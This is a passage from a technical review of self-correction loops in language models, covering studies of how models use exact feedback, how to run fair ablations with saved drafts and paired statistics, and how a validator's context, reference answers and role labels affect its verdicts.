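A program that computes the feedback avoids most of these doubts about its quality. A different group, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check completely. There were 480 cases in each of three families:

- Exact-length tasks require a text of a set number of words, between 10 and 500, that includes three to five given words or phrases.
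- Lexical tasks require particular words to appear, to stand at given positions or to end given sentences.
- Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and also forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

After each failed draft, the program reported every remaining violation. For an exact-length task, the report included the current and required word counts, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The model had up to eight revisions and succeeded only if a single draft met all the rules. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

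| Model | Exact length: first draft → final (%) | Lexical: first draft → final (%) | Compositional: first draft → final (%) | Mean final success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
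| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

The exact-length column is the most useful for judging revision, because hardly any first draft succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, reached 79.4% there, while the much larger Qwen3 32B reached 30.0%.

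The repair rate also differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 29% of its failed exact-length drafts in the first round, then 45%, 58% and 75% of the remaining failures in the next three. With a constant 29% repair rate, the accuracy recursion predicts about 75% success after four rounds, but the model reached 96%. Its later drafts were probably closer to the target, so they needed smaller corrections. Qwen3 14B never repaired more than 5% of its remaining failures in a round, and its rate was below 1% from the fifth round onwards.

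### The same drafts and the same requests

Llama's lead could have come from better first drafts, so Jiang, Liu and colleagues had different models revise the same drafts for 240 exact-length tasks. Llama 3.1 8B turned 85.4% of GLM-4 9B's drafts into successful texts, while GLM did so for 8.3%. Across six such comparisons with GLM, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points. Removing the drafts that were already successful hardly changed this range.

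The team then examined single edits by keeping each draft fixed and changing only the target length. In the feedback, they told the model to add or delete between 1 and 50 words. Plotting the median change in length against the requested change gives a curve for each model. If the median edit always matched the request, the curve would be a straight diagonal line.

Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction for 90.1% of requests. Qwen3 8B did so for only 47.4%, and it left the word count unchanged in about half of cases. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too many words and add too few. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. The curves had much the same shape on a second set of texts, so they reflect stable tendencies of each model.

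A model with a good curve can still fail often. Gemma 2 9B's median edits stayed fairly close to the diagonal, but it completed only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, where missing by one word counts as failure. The curves were also only modestly useful for predicting edits in the full loop. Using each model's own curve instead of a shared one reduced the average error from 17.45 words to 15.54, but for six of the nine models, predicting no change would have been more accurate.

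Instruction tuning and prompt format both had large effects on task completion. With plain-text prompts, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B completed 0.6% of the exact-length tasks and the instruction-tuned version completed 47.7%. The tuned version completed 79.0% when the prompts used its chat format. A researcher who doesn't use that format could mistake a prompt problem for an inability to use feedback.

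### Repeated drafts and earlier dialogue

In failed runs, models often repeated an earlier draft exactly. This happened at least once in 84.8% of the failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of the lexical ones and 90.2% of the compositional ones. The last three drafts were identical in about half of the failed exact-length and lexical runs and in 71% of the failed compositional ones.

The team ran 12 models locally, always selecting the most likely next token. This encourages repetition, but it doesn't seem to explain the models' low scores. On 60 exact-length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's average success rate was 83.9% with some randomness in token selection and 83.3% without it. Qwen3 14B did slightly worse with randomness.

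Among exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts were much less likely to succeed by the eighth revision, even after adjusting for the size of the remaining error. This is a correlation, and repetition may not cause the failures, because a model may repeat itself when it cannot solve the task.

To test whether the earlier dialogue kept models stuck, Jiang, Liu and colleagues took runs that had begun to repeat and continued each one twice, once with the whole dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and the current report. On selected exact-length runs, removing the earlier dialogue made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to write a new draft next, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more likely. Final success rose much less, from 9 to 18 of 83 runs for Llama and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM. Llama's gain fell just short of the usual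 threshold for significance in an exact test (*p* = 0.064).

The benefit did not carry over reliably to other models and tasks. In nine other model and task combinations, removing the dialogue changed the chance of a new draft by between −61 and +36 percentage points, but final success barely changed in most of them. Part of the harm arises when a model repeats itself at the first revision. Removing the earlier dialogue then recreates the prompt that produced the repeat, and a model that always picks the most likely token will probably produce it again.

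The team continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded. Ten of those 12 were among the 24 Llama runs, so a limit of eight rounds understated what that model could do.

### Editing the draft instead of sending a message

Feedback usually comes in a new message below a draft that still contains the error. Choi and colleagues tested an alternative called in-place feedback, in which someone edits the mistake in the draft, deletes the text that depends on it, and lets the model continue from there. In their main experiments, GPT-5-mini made the edits, following comments from a feedback writer that had access to the answer.

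They also ran a condition that separates the edit from the continuation. It used the same editor but sent the edited draft to the model as a new message after the full earlier dialogue. The experiment used GPQA questions without answer options and MATH-hard, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Model and benchmark | First draft (%) | Ordinary feedback (%) | Edited draft in a new message (%) | In-place feedback (%) |
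|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-hard | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |

On GPQA, most of the advantage of in-place feedback came from the edit. For Gemma, the edited draft raised the score 24.6 points above the score with ordinary feedback, and continuing directly from that draft added only 1.6 more. An edit can include a step that the small model could not have written, so some of this gain comes from GPT-5-mini's reasoning. When the feedback identified the error but did not explain how to fix it, the advantage shrank from 23 points to 7 for Qwen and from 26 to 4 for Gemma.

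ZebraLogic gives a purer test of uptake, because the feedback stated the correct value of each reported cell. With ordinary feedback, the models preserved more than 90% of their correct cells in every round. Over ten rounds, however, they accepted less and less of the feedback, and the share of unreported errors they corrected eventually fell below 10%. In-place feedback raised both the acceptance rate and the correction rate for unreported errors in the later rounds, but the model still sometimes overwrote a corrected cell later in its reasoning.

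When the ordinary loop retained only the latest draft and feedback, models were worse at keeping correct cells, but Gemma and Llama were better at fixing errors that the feedback had not mentioned. A researcher who shortens the history to stop repetition should therefore also check whether the model breaks correct cells.

All five models in this comparison were open, with at most 70 billion parameters. The editing was also unreliable. Another model reviewed the edits to Gemma's answers on MATH-hard and judged only 40.6% of them appropriate. Careful human edits might help more.

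### How lasting is the problem?

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both completed at least 98.8% of the tasks in every family, including exact-length tasks on which more than 90% of their first drafts had failed. This is strong evidence against a general inability to act on correct feedback. Claims about language models in general that rest on Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 are therefore out of date for rules of this kind.

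Even these models needed several attempts. After one exact report, GPT-5.6 Sol had completed only 32.4% of the exact-length tasks and Claude Opus 5 only 42.4%. A product that allows only one revision would get much less from a perfect validator than the final scores suggest.

The two studies also test different abilities. Telling a model that its text needs seven more words specifies the correction almost completely, and making it requires no new knowledge, but a model given an explanation of its mistake in an AIME problem may still have to do most of the mathematics. Near-perfect scores on word counts therefore don't show that the same models would use every correct comment on a hard proof. The strongest models would also solve many of the 2025 questions on the first attempt, so a new test of this kind needs harder questions.

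*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* does not cover subjective goals, incomplete feedback or conditions that change during the task. Its exact-length rules also do little to protect a text's meaning, since a model can satisfy them by adding filler and keeping the required phrases. When a later check also required that an automatic contradiction score not rise during revision, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell from 88.1% to 42.1%. This rule is harsh, because even a tiny increase counts as a failure, but a program that only counts words and looks for phrases cannot detect this kind of damage.

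## Running a fair ablation: shared drafts, separate factors and sample size

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. In a self-correction loop, most parts change the final score by only a few percentage points, and a fresh set of first drafts can easily change it by as much. A fair ablation therefore follows this order:

1. Generate the first drafts once and save them.
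2. Give every arm the same drafts, including the correct ones.
3. Change one factor between any two arms that you want to compare.
4. Fix the stop rule and the budget of calls or tokens.
5. Tune the prompts on other questions, then leave them alone.
6. Score the validator's verdicts on the saved drafts, and score the final answers separately.

The last step shows where a change had its effect. A better validator may catch more errors without raising the final score if the reviser cannot fix the extra ones. Saved drafts make only the first round strictly comparable, because each arm revises its own answers from the second round on. Papers should therefore report the first round separately.

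A written plan keeps researchers from choosing the comparison after seeing the results. *PaperAnchor* (2026), which studies AI agents that write papers, recorded its arms, outcomes and comparisons before the first session. It paired sessions that had the same code repository, planted errors and review, and differed only in the writer's prompt or model.

*An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, 2026) gives some evidence for tuning on separate data. Its system names emotions in video clips and rewrites its own prompts after mistakes. The system tried each new prompt on 60 clips set aside for testing prompts, and the final scores came from 480 others. Removing this trial step lowered the final F-score by 3.0 points, more than removing any other component.

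### What goes wrong without saved drafts

*Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns a long document into a checklist of rules and a set of small checking programs. A model drafts an answer with the checklist in its prompt. If the programs find at least two violations, the model revises the draft. With the model Kimi K2.5, the full system passed 406 of 1,899 tasks, compared with 382 without the correction step.

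The paper also reports how often the correction step ran, as every ablation of this kind should. It ran on 61.7% of the tasks, or about 1,170, so the net gain of 24 passes is about one extra pass for every 49 revisions.

In the version without correction, the programs still checked each draft and found enough violations on 63.7% of the tasks. Both versions wrote their drafts the same way, at temperature zero, so the two rates should have been identical. The gap is about 38 tasks, more than the 24 passes credited to the correction step. Either the drafts or the checking programs must have differed between the runs, and some of the apparent gain may come from that difference. With saved drafts and programs, the version without correction would not have needed its own run, because its score is the score of the drafts.

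A net gain can also hide losses. In Qi and colleagues' system, any revision that isn't empty replaces the draft, even if the draft was right and the revision is wrong. They write that correction can never silently break a correct answer, but their reason is only that the system keeps the draft when the revision is empty.

### Scoring failed drafts and the whole set

Su and Su (2026), in *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, show why papers need both kinds of score. Their feedback comes from a program that checks the equations in a written solution. A false equation is not always a mistake, since a proof by contradiction may state one in order to reject it. The feedback in one arm listed every false equation, and in another it listed only those that a second model judged the solution to be asserting. In a third arm, it was a general request to review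 the answer. All three arms revised the same 200 Qwen2.5-7B answers to GSM8K questions, and each question had the same random seed in every arm.

| Feedback | Wrong answers repaired (of 76) | Correct answers lost (of 124) | Correct at the end (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request | 2 | 1 | 125 |
| Every false equation | 5 | 3 | 126 |
| Asserted false equations only | 1 | 0 | 125 |

On the failed drafts alone, reporting every false equation looks five times as good as filtering them. On the whole set it leads by only one question, because it also made three correct answers wrong. The whole-set score alone would also mislead, since it makes the two methods look interchangeable even though the filtered arm gave feedback on only seven of the 76 wrong answers and the unfiltered arm on 31.

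*SGLayout* (Chen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) scored an ablation only on drafts that had failed. The system writes programs that draw chip layouts, and a language model turns errors from the checks into a repair plan. With this planner, 48.68% of the failed layouts passed within two more rounds and 65.79% within four. Without it, the figures were 28.00% and 46.67%.

These percentages are consistent with 76 failed drafts in one arm and 75 in the other, so the arms evidently did not start from the same drafts. One extra draft cannot explain the difference between 50 repairs and 35, but the two sets of failures may also have differed in difficulty.

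The same checks stopped the loop and graded the result, so drafts that passed were not revised. Scoring only the failures therefore could not hide any damage that the checks would detect. The benchmark's checks had been corrected by hand, and a deployed version would have less protection without those corrections. In a separate test of the automatically written checks, the published rates imply that they rejected four of 20 sound layouts. A deployed loop would send such layouts to the reviser, and a score based only on faulty drafts would not show what happened to them.

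### Rerunning the loop or reconstructing it from logs

"Without a validator" can mean that the loop accepts every draft or that it revises every draft. If the loop produces a single answer, researchers can get the result for accepting every draft from saved drafts alone. Revising every draft requires new model calls, because the logs contain no revisions of drafts that the validator accepted.

Neither result is available from the logs of an agent whose decisions each depend on the previous one. In *Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring*, Ibrahim (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B choose software requirements from a structured catalogue for 37 project descriptions. A program rejected any choice that broke the catalogue's rules, and the model tried again. Only two of the 37 final specifications (5.4%) contained a violation.

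For the condition without a validator, Ibrahim reused the logs instead of running the system again, and counted every project with at least one rejection as an uncorrected failure. This gave 19 of 37 (51.4%). The method assumes that each rejected choice, or some other violation, would have remained at the end. In one logged case, the program rejected a selection because a mandatory item was missing, but an unchecked run might have added that item at a later step. An uncaught mistake could also have caused new ones in projects where the validated run went smoothly. The true figure could therefore be lower or higher.

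Ibrahim also ran a plain language model with no validator, and 64.9% of its specifications broke a rule. But this was apparently a simpler system that did not work through the catalogue step by step. The ablation still lacks a run of the full system with only the validator switched off.

The reconstruction also guaranteed that any difference between the two arms would favour the validator. A specification could end with a violation only if the validator had rejected something earlier, so every project that failed with the validator also failed in the reconstructed arm. The outcomes differed in 17 projects, which are the 17 of the 19 projects with rejections where the loop cleared every violation. The reported *p* < 0.001 adds no information beyond that count.

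### How few questions carry the evidence

When the loop leaves correct drafts alone, only the incorrect ones count toward the sample for measuring repair. At 80% initial accuracy, 500 questions provide 100 drafts to repair. If the reviser fixes 20 of them, the 95% interval for its repair rate runs from about 13% to 29%. At 95% initial accuracy, there are only 25 drafts to repair.

Measuring retention also requires a large sample, because at 80% accuracy a one-point drop in the retention rate cancels a four-point gain in the repair rate. Su and Su saw no losses among 124 correct answers when they filtered the feedback, but the 95% interval for the true loss rate extends to 2.9%. On a harder benchmark, where only 32 first drafts were correct, it extends to 10.9%.

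Harder questions produce more wrong drafts to repair but fewer correct ones that revision could break. If revising every draft is too expensive, a study can revise all the wrong drafts and a random sample of the correct ones, then combine the repair rate and the breakage rate using the formula for a single round.

### Paired intervals and McNemar's test

When two arms answer the same questions, the analysis should keep each question's two results together. A paired bootstrap does this by drawing questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the original size, and using both arms' results for each question drawn. It then calculates the difference in accuracy between the arms. It repeats the draw and the calculation thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

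In Su and Su's experiment, the two kinds of equation feedback led to the same outcome on 193 of 200 questions. The paired interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −2 to +3 percentage points. An unpaired interval would have extended more than nine points on either side.

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the arms differ. If neither arm is better, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one. Four of the seven differing questions favoured reporting every false equation and three favoured filtering, which gives *p* = 1. The interval still allows a three-point advantage for one of the methods, so this result does not show that they are equally accurate. To claim equivalence, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

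Ray and Goyal's text-adventure experiment, which compared ways of reporting a failed command, gives a much clearer result. With the full information in prose, Qwen won 21 games that it lost with the raw error. It won no games only with the raw error. The chance that 21 fair coin tosses all land the same way is

2 × (1/2)²¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

The factor of 2 is there because the result could have favoured either arm. Llama had the same counts, 21 and none.

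Running several tests raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Holm's correction sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. No corrected value may exceed 1 or fall below the one before it. Ray and Goyal planned four comparisons for each model. These are Qwen's, with the counts in the second and third rows worked out from the published *p*-values:

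| Comparison | Games won only with the first | Games won only with the second | Exact *p* | Multiplied by | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose and raw error | 21 | 0 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Keyed record and raw error | 24 | 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Keyed record and location only | 20 | 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Keyed record and prose | one more than the second | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

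If the two arms differ on fewer than six questions, McNemar's exact test cannot reach *p* < 0.05, even when all of those questions favour the same arm. Most ablations have less lopsided results. Suppose that, out of 100 failed drafts, arm A repairs 20 that arm B does not, and arm B repairs 10 that arm A does not. The repair rates differ by ten percentage points, but the *p*-value is 0.10. With twice as many drafts and the same proportions, it is 0.013.

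By the same reasoning, the 24 passes credited to Qi and colleagues' correction step would be significant only if fewer than about 150 tasks had different outcomes with and without the step. Qi and colleagues do not report how many did. Their test statistic for the full system against ordinary prompting implies that about 360 tasks differed, with roughly 237 gained and 123 lost.

A larger sample can turn an uncertain result into a clear one. *ACE* (2026) compared two systems for editing slides and found that one followed instructions better. The difference was similar in size on 53 tasks and on all 94, but it was significant only on the full set. Adding data after a disappointing result makes false positives more likely unless the stopping point was fixed in advance. *ACE* justifies the larger sample on the grounds that it is the complete benchmark. For one of its tests, with 35 wins and 21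 losses, it reports a *p* of 0.04, which is consistent with a one-sided test; the two-sided value is 0.08.

### Repeat runs are not new questions

Running each arm several times shows how much the results vary by chance, but three attempts at one game provide less information than one attempt at each of three games. When Ray and Goyal had Qwen play 20 games three times each, they resampled whole games, keeping each game's three attempts together. The keyed record's lead over the raw error was 45 points, with an interval from 23 to 67. Treating the 60 attempts in each arm as independent would have narrowed the interval to roughly 29 to 61.

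The same problem arises when one question supplies many items. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) studied how language models grade individual steps of mathematical solutions. When they accounted for related errors among steps from the same problem, their standard errors became 3 to 3.5 times as large.

They also tested what to tell a grading model about its past bias, with four runs for each version of the message. A single overall figure raised accuracy by about as much as a detailed profile, roughly five to six points, and the intervals overlapped. But overlap is a weak test of whether two versions differ, because an interval for the paired difference can exclude zero even when the separate intervals overlap.

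### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

Suppose that a team can give its validator extra context about the task, commented examples, both or neither. These illustrative scores are percentages of correct final answers:

| | No commented examples | Commented examples |
|---|---|---|
| No extra context | 70 | 73 |
| Extra context | 74 | 74 |

Removing the comments from the full system doesn't change the score, and removing the context lowers it by one point. A team that ran only these two ablations might conclude that neither part matters and drop both, which would lower the score by four points. Context alone adds four points to the bare system and comments alone add three, so each part helps, but they mostly fix the same errors.

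Testing only additions would also mislead, because summing the gains of four and three points predicts a score of 77 for the full system. The interaction is the actual score minus this prediction, or 74 − 77 = −3.

Rashno and Zulkernine removed components only from their full system. Removing the validator lowered the F-score by just 0.5 points. The other checks may have made up for its absence, and they report no confidence interval for the difference.

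Qi and colleagues' ablation comes close to testing all four combinations of the checklist and the correction loop (here including the checking programs):

| | No correction loop | Correction loop |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 17.22% | 18.33% |
| Checklist | 19.59% | 21.40% |

The checklist added 2.37 points without the loop and 3.07 with it. This interaction of 0.70 points is weak evidence that the two parts help each other, because it amounts to only 13 tasks out of 1,899 and the arms did not share saved drafts. The version with neither part also lacked the step that compiles the document, so more than two factors changed.

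A full factorial design runs every combination of factors on the same drafts. Two factors that are either on or off need four arms, and three need eight. In the illustrative example, the average effect of context is 2.5 points, the mean of its four-point gain without comments and its one-point gain with them. The average effect of comments is 1.5 points. Papers should report the separate gains beside these averages, because a developer there who already uses context would gain nothing from adding comments.

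Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many questions if the arms have independent errors of similar size, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large. In a test of 500 questions, the three-point interaction in the example would be a net difference of 15 answers.

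## Varying the validator's context and its commented examples

"Extra context" and "commented examples" can each mean many kinds of text in a validator's prompt. For example, extra context could be a search result, which supplies facts about the question, or a marking scheme, which changes what counts as an error. Anyone running an ablation therefore has to specify exactly which text they add, and whether the generator and the reviser also receive it.

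### What a validator may see

| Input | How it can help | How it can bias the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | They define a correct answer | They may include requirements that the generator never received |
| Draft answer | It is the thing to judge | A confident, tidy answer may look correct |
| Draft's reasoning | The validator can look for the first faulty step | A plausible argument may win it over, or a harmless slip may make it reject a correct answer |
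| Sources | They can settle factual claims | The passage may be outdated or off the point |
| Tool results | They show what a program or calculation really produces | A program can run without errors and still answer the wrong question |
| Rubric | It makes verdicts more consistent | A long list of possible faults may encourage rejections |
| Earlier attempts and messages | They show which answers have already failed | The validator may assume that the latest draft must be better |
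| Reference answer | The validator only has to compare two answers | It may reject a valid answer that looks different |

A validator that has the reference answer is an oracle. A deployed system can use any of the other inputs that are available when it runs.

### CRITIC with and without tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested what tool results add. For question answering, the model drafted an answer with step-by-step reasoning, searched Google, read up to 400 characters from the top page and wrote a critique. It then revised its answer, for up to three rounds. The version without search used the same prompt, but the model made up the evidence itself.

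Keeping the prompt fixed is good practice because it gives both versions the same format and examples. But invented evidence could mislead a model more than no evidence would, so a third arm that requests a critique without any evidence would be useful.

The table shows ChatGPT's results on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
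|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with reasoning, no correction | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| CRITIC without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| CRITIC with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| Search while drafting, no correction | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| Search while drafting, then CRITIC | 60.4 | 75.5 | 37.9 |
| CRITIC with search, oracle protects correct drafts | 69.6 | 80.9 | 44.3 |

Real search results account for two-thirds of CRITIC's gain on AmbigNQ and nearly all of it on HotpotQA. The comparison is unfair in Kamoi and colleagues' sense, so it does not show that searching after drafting is better than searching before.

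The fourth and fifth rows come closer to a fair test. They start from ReAct, which alternates reasoning with searches. CRITIC raised ReAct's score by 8.4 points on AmbigNQ but lowered it by 1.2 on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA it raised the score by 11.8 points, but ReAct had started 9.2 points below the ordinary draft, so most of that gain only brought it up to the draft's level.

Tools mattered less when ChatGPT solved maths problems by writing programs. On GSM8K, its score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with feedback from a Python interpreter and to 77.0% without it. On TabMWP, a set of problems about tables, it rose from 75.0% to 89.0% with the interpreter and to 87.0% without. Most of these gains therefore came from rechecking the answer or from the wording of the correction prompt. The older model text-davinci-003 improved on GSM8K only with the interpreter, gaining 2.1 points with it and losing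 1.8 without.

In a third experiment, the models had to continue passages of text without using toxic language. The Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service, provided the feedback, stopped the loop and graded the result. With this feedback, ChatGPT's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When the model scored its own text instead, the chance rose from 19.2% to 22.3%. Since the same program was both validator and grader, the validator was effectively an oracle. ChatGPT can therefore lower a score it receives, but the improvement might be smaller on a different toxicity measure.

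### Judges with and without a reference answer

A judge with the reference answer still makes mistakes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the reference. Combining the ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 designs, which averaged 96.5% accuracy.

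That figure partly measures agreement among the designs, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict as the truth if at least 90% of the designs gave it. They resolved only the other 47 items by hand. All 60 designs agreed on 429 items, so none could score below 71.5%. On the 47 disputed items, designs that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

Because every judge had the reference, the study can't show how much the reference helped. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5-72B write critiques of mathematical solutions, then trained the same model on those critiques. Without a reference solution, the model often approved wrong steps, which they call rubber-stamping. When it had a reference solution, its critiques made better training data.

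With the reference, the model sometimes approved every step of a wrong solution and then rejected the final answer because it did not match. The verdict is right, but the reviser learns only that the solution is wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore kept a critique only if the model, now without the reference, judged the critique's corrected solution to be fully correct. Overall, 51.4% of the critiques passed, with rates ranging from 91.8% on GSM8K problems to 27.1% on olympiad problems. This filter is imperfect because it relies on the kind of unaided judgement that had led to rubber-stamping.

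They also paired correct solutions with different correct solutions as references. This is worth copying when testing any judge that is given a reference, because it shows whether the judge rejects valid solutions that differ from the reference.

After training, the model no longer received references. Its success at correcting deliberately wrong solutions rose from 39.7% to 50.0%, but its success on its own solutions rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. These results concern training, and a reference in the prompt could have a larger or smaller effect. Cupiał and colleagues varied the prompt and found that giving their teacher the final answer helped students far more on language puzzles than on mathematics. Neither study isolates the reference's effect on the judge's verdict. To measure it, researchers should run one judge on the same saved drafts with and without the reference, and report how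 many correct and wrong drafts it accepts each time.

The order of the two answers can also matter. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) has a model compare the answer with the reference twice, in opposite orders, and averages the scores. Accept-or-reject verdicts can't be usefully averaged, but a verdict that changes with the order identifies a case for a person to check.

### Attributing the same error to another source

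A validator may also judge the same words differently depending on where they appear. Chat models receive text in labelled roles, such as user messages, tool results and their own earlier output. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels affect how readily a model flags an error.

They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's own earlier reasoning. They kept only tasks in which the model didn't flag the claim over the next two turns, then asked it to audit its reasoning. In the other arms, they repeated the claim word for word before the request, as a user message, a calculator result or a note in the system's memory. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the tested models, judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. Each row below covers 30 tasks.

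| Model and task | Own reasoning only (%) | Repeated as user message (%) | Repeated as tool result (%) | Repeated as memory note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
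| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 83.3 |

At least one new label significantly raised the rate in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating a claim may itself draw the model's attention to it, so the team also tried repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning. The rate rose by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. In another control, with Qwen2.5-72B, putting the claim in plain markup raised the rate from 16.7% to 40.0%, while presenting it as a memory note raised it to 70.0%. Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text therefore explains a little under half of the effect.

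The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Changing the label had no significant effect on final answers, though 30 tasks are too few to rule out a useful effect. Flagging errors matters more with a separate validator, because the reviser can only respond to errors that the validator reports.

Every claim in the main experiment was wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether a new label also makes models reject correct claims. The percentages also don't estimate how often models miss errors in ordinary use, because the team had selected tasks on which the models failed. The prompt can also cancel the label's benefit. In a related test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from a memory note 3.3% of the time, but 70% of the time when told to treat the note as true without checking it.

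A model that reviews its answer in the same conversation sees the draft as its own output, while a separate validator usually sees it in a user message. The two setups differ in both the draft's role label and the presence of the earlier dialogue, so any difference in results could come from either. An ablation should therefore present the draft in the same role in every arm.

### Giving the generator the same information

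A validator's prompt often describes the task more fully than the generator's. The loop can then raise the score just by passing on an instruction that the generator should have had from the start.

Huang and colleagues found this problem in a writing task from *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023). The model had to write coherent sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, and its score was the share of concepts it included. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to find the missing ones. Huang and colleagues reran the experiment with GPT-3.5, then added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to include all the concepts.

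| First prompt | First draft (1 call) | After self-correction (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the full requirement | 81.8 | 75.1 |

Self-correction appears to add 8.1 points with the original prompt but subtracts 6.7 with the complete prompt. The extra sentence in the complete prompt improved the first draft by 28.8 points, over three times what the loop had gained with six more calls.

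The control gives the generator, before it writes a draft, the same task information as the validator. This includes the rubric, format rules, permitted sources and definitions, but not information that depends on the draft, such as the error message from running its code.

Running both versions of the first prompt is worthwhile. If the loop helps only with the incomplete version, the developer should fix the prompt and may not need the loop.

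### Commented examples and their controls

Commented examples also contain information about the task. A few-shot prompt (one with worked examples) shows the validator several past drafts, each with its verdict and perhaps an explanation. An improvement could come from the explanations, the verdicts, the longer prompt or just seeing similar problems.

In the table, each version of an example follows the draft that gave $30,000 as the total income in Valerie's problem.

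| Condition | Text after the draft |
|---|---|
| No examples | The prompt omits the whole example |
| Verdict only | "Reject." |
| Matching comment | "Reject. The question asks what all three people earn, and the draft gives only the mother's income." |
| Swapped comment | "Reject. The draft counts 15 days of yogurt instead of 30." |
| Filler of equal length | "Reject. This is one of many arithmetic exercises about families, shopping and other parts of daily life." |
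| Comment written without the answer | "Reject. The mother earns $15,000, not $30,000." |

Comparing examples that carry only verdicts against no examples measures the effect of seeing other drafts and their labels. Adding matching comments measures the effect of the comments as a whole, including their length, and comparing matching comments with filler removes most of the effect of length. Swapping comments between examples tests whether each explanation has to belong to its example. As with placebo feedback, a wrong comment can also do harm, so the filler condition is needed to tell whether swapped comments merely lose the benefit of matching ones or also do damage.

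Swaps should stay within a verdict. Otherwise an accepted draft may carry an explanation of its supposed error, and the example will contradict itself.

The last row tests whether the comment writer needs the ground truth. In that row, the writer had the verdict that the draft was wrong but not the correct answer, and it blamed the one figure that was right. A writer with neither may defend a wrong draft, which changes the verdict as well as the comment. In both cases the paper should report how many comments were wrong. Using ground truth to write the examples does not make the validator an oracle, because developers can prepare the examples from solved problems before deployment.

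### Evidence from examples with explanations

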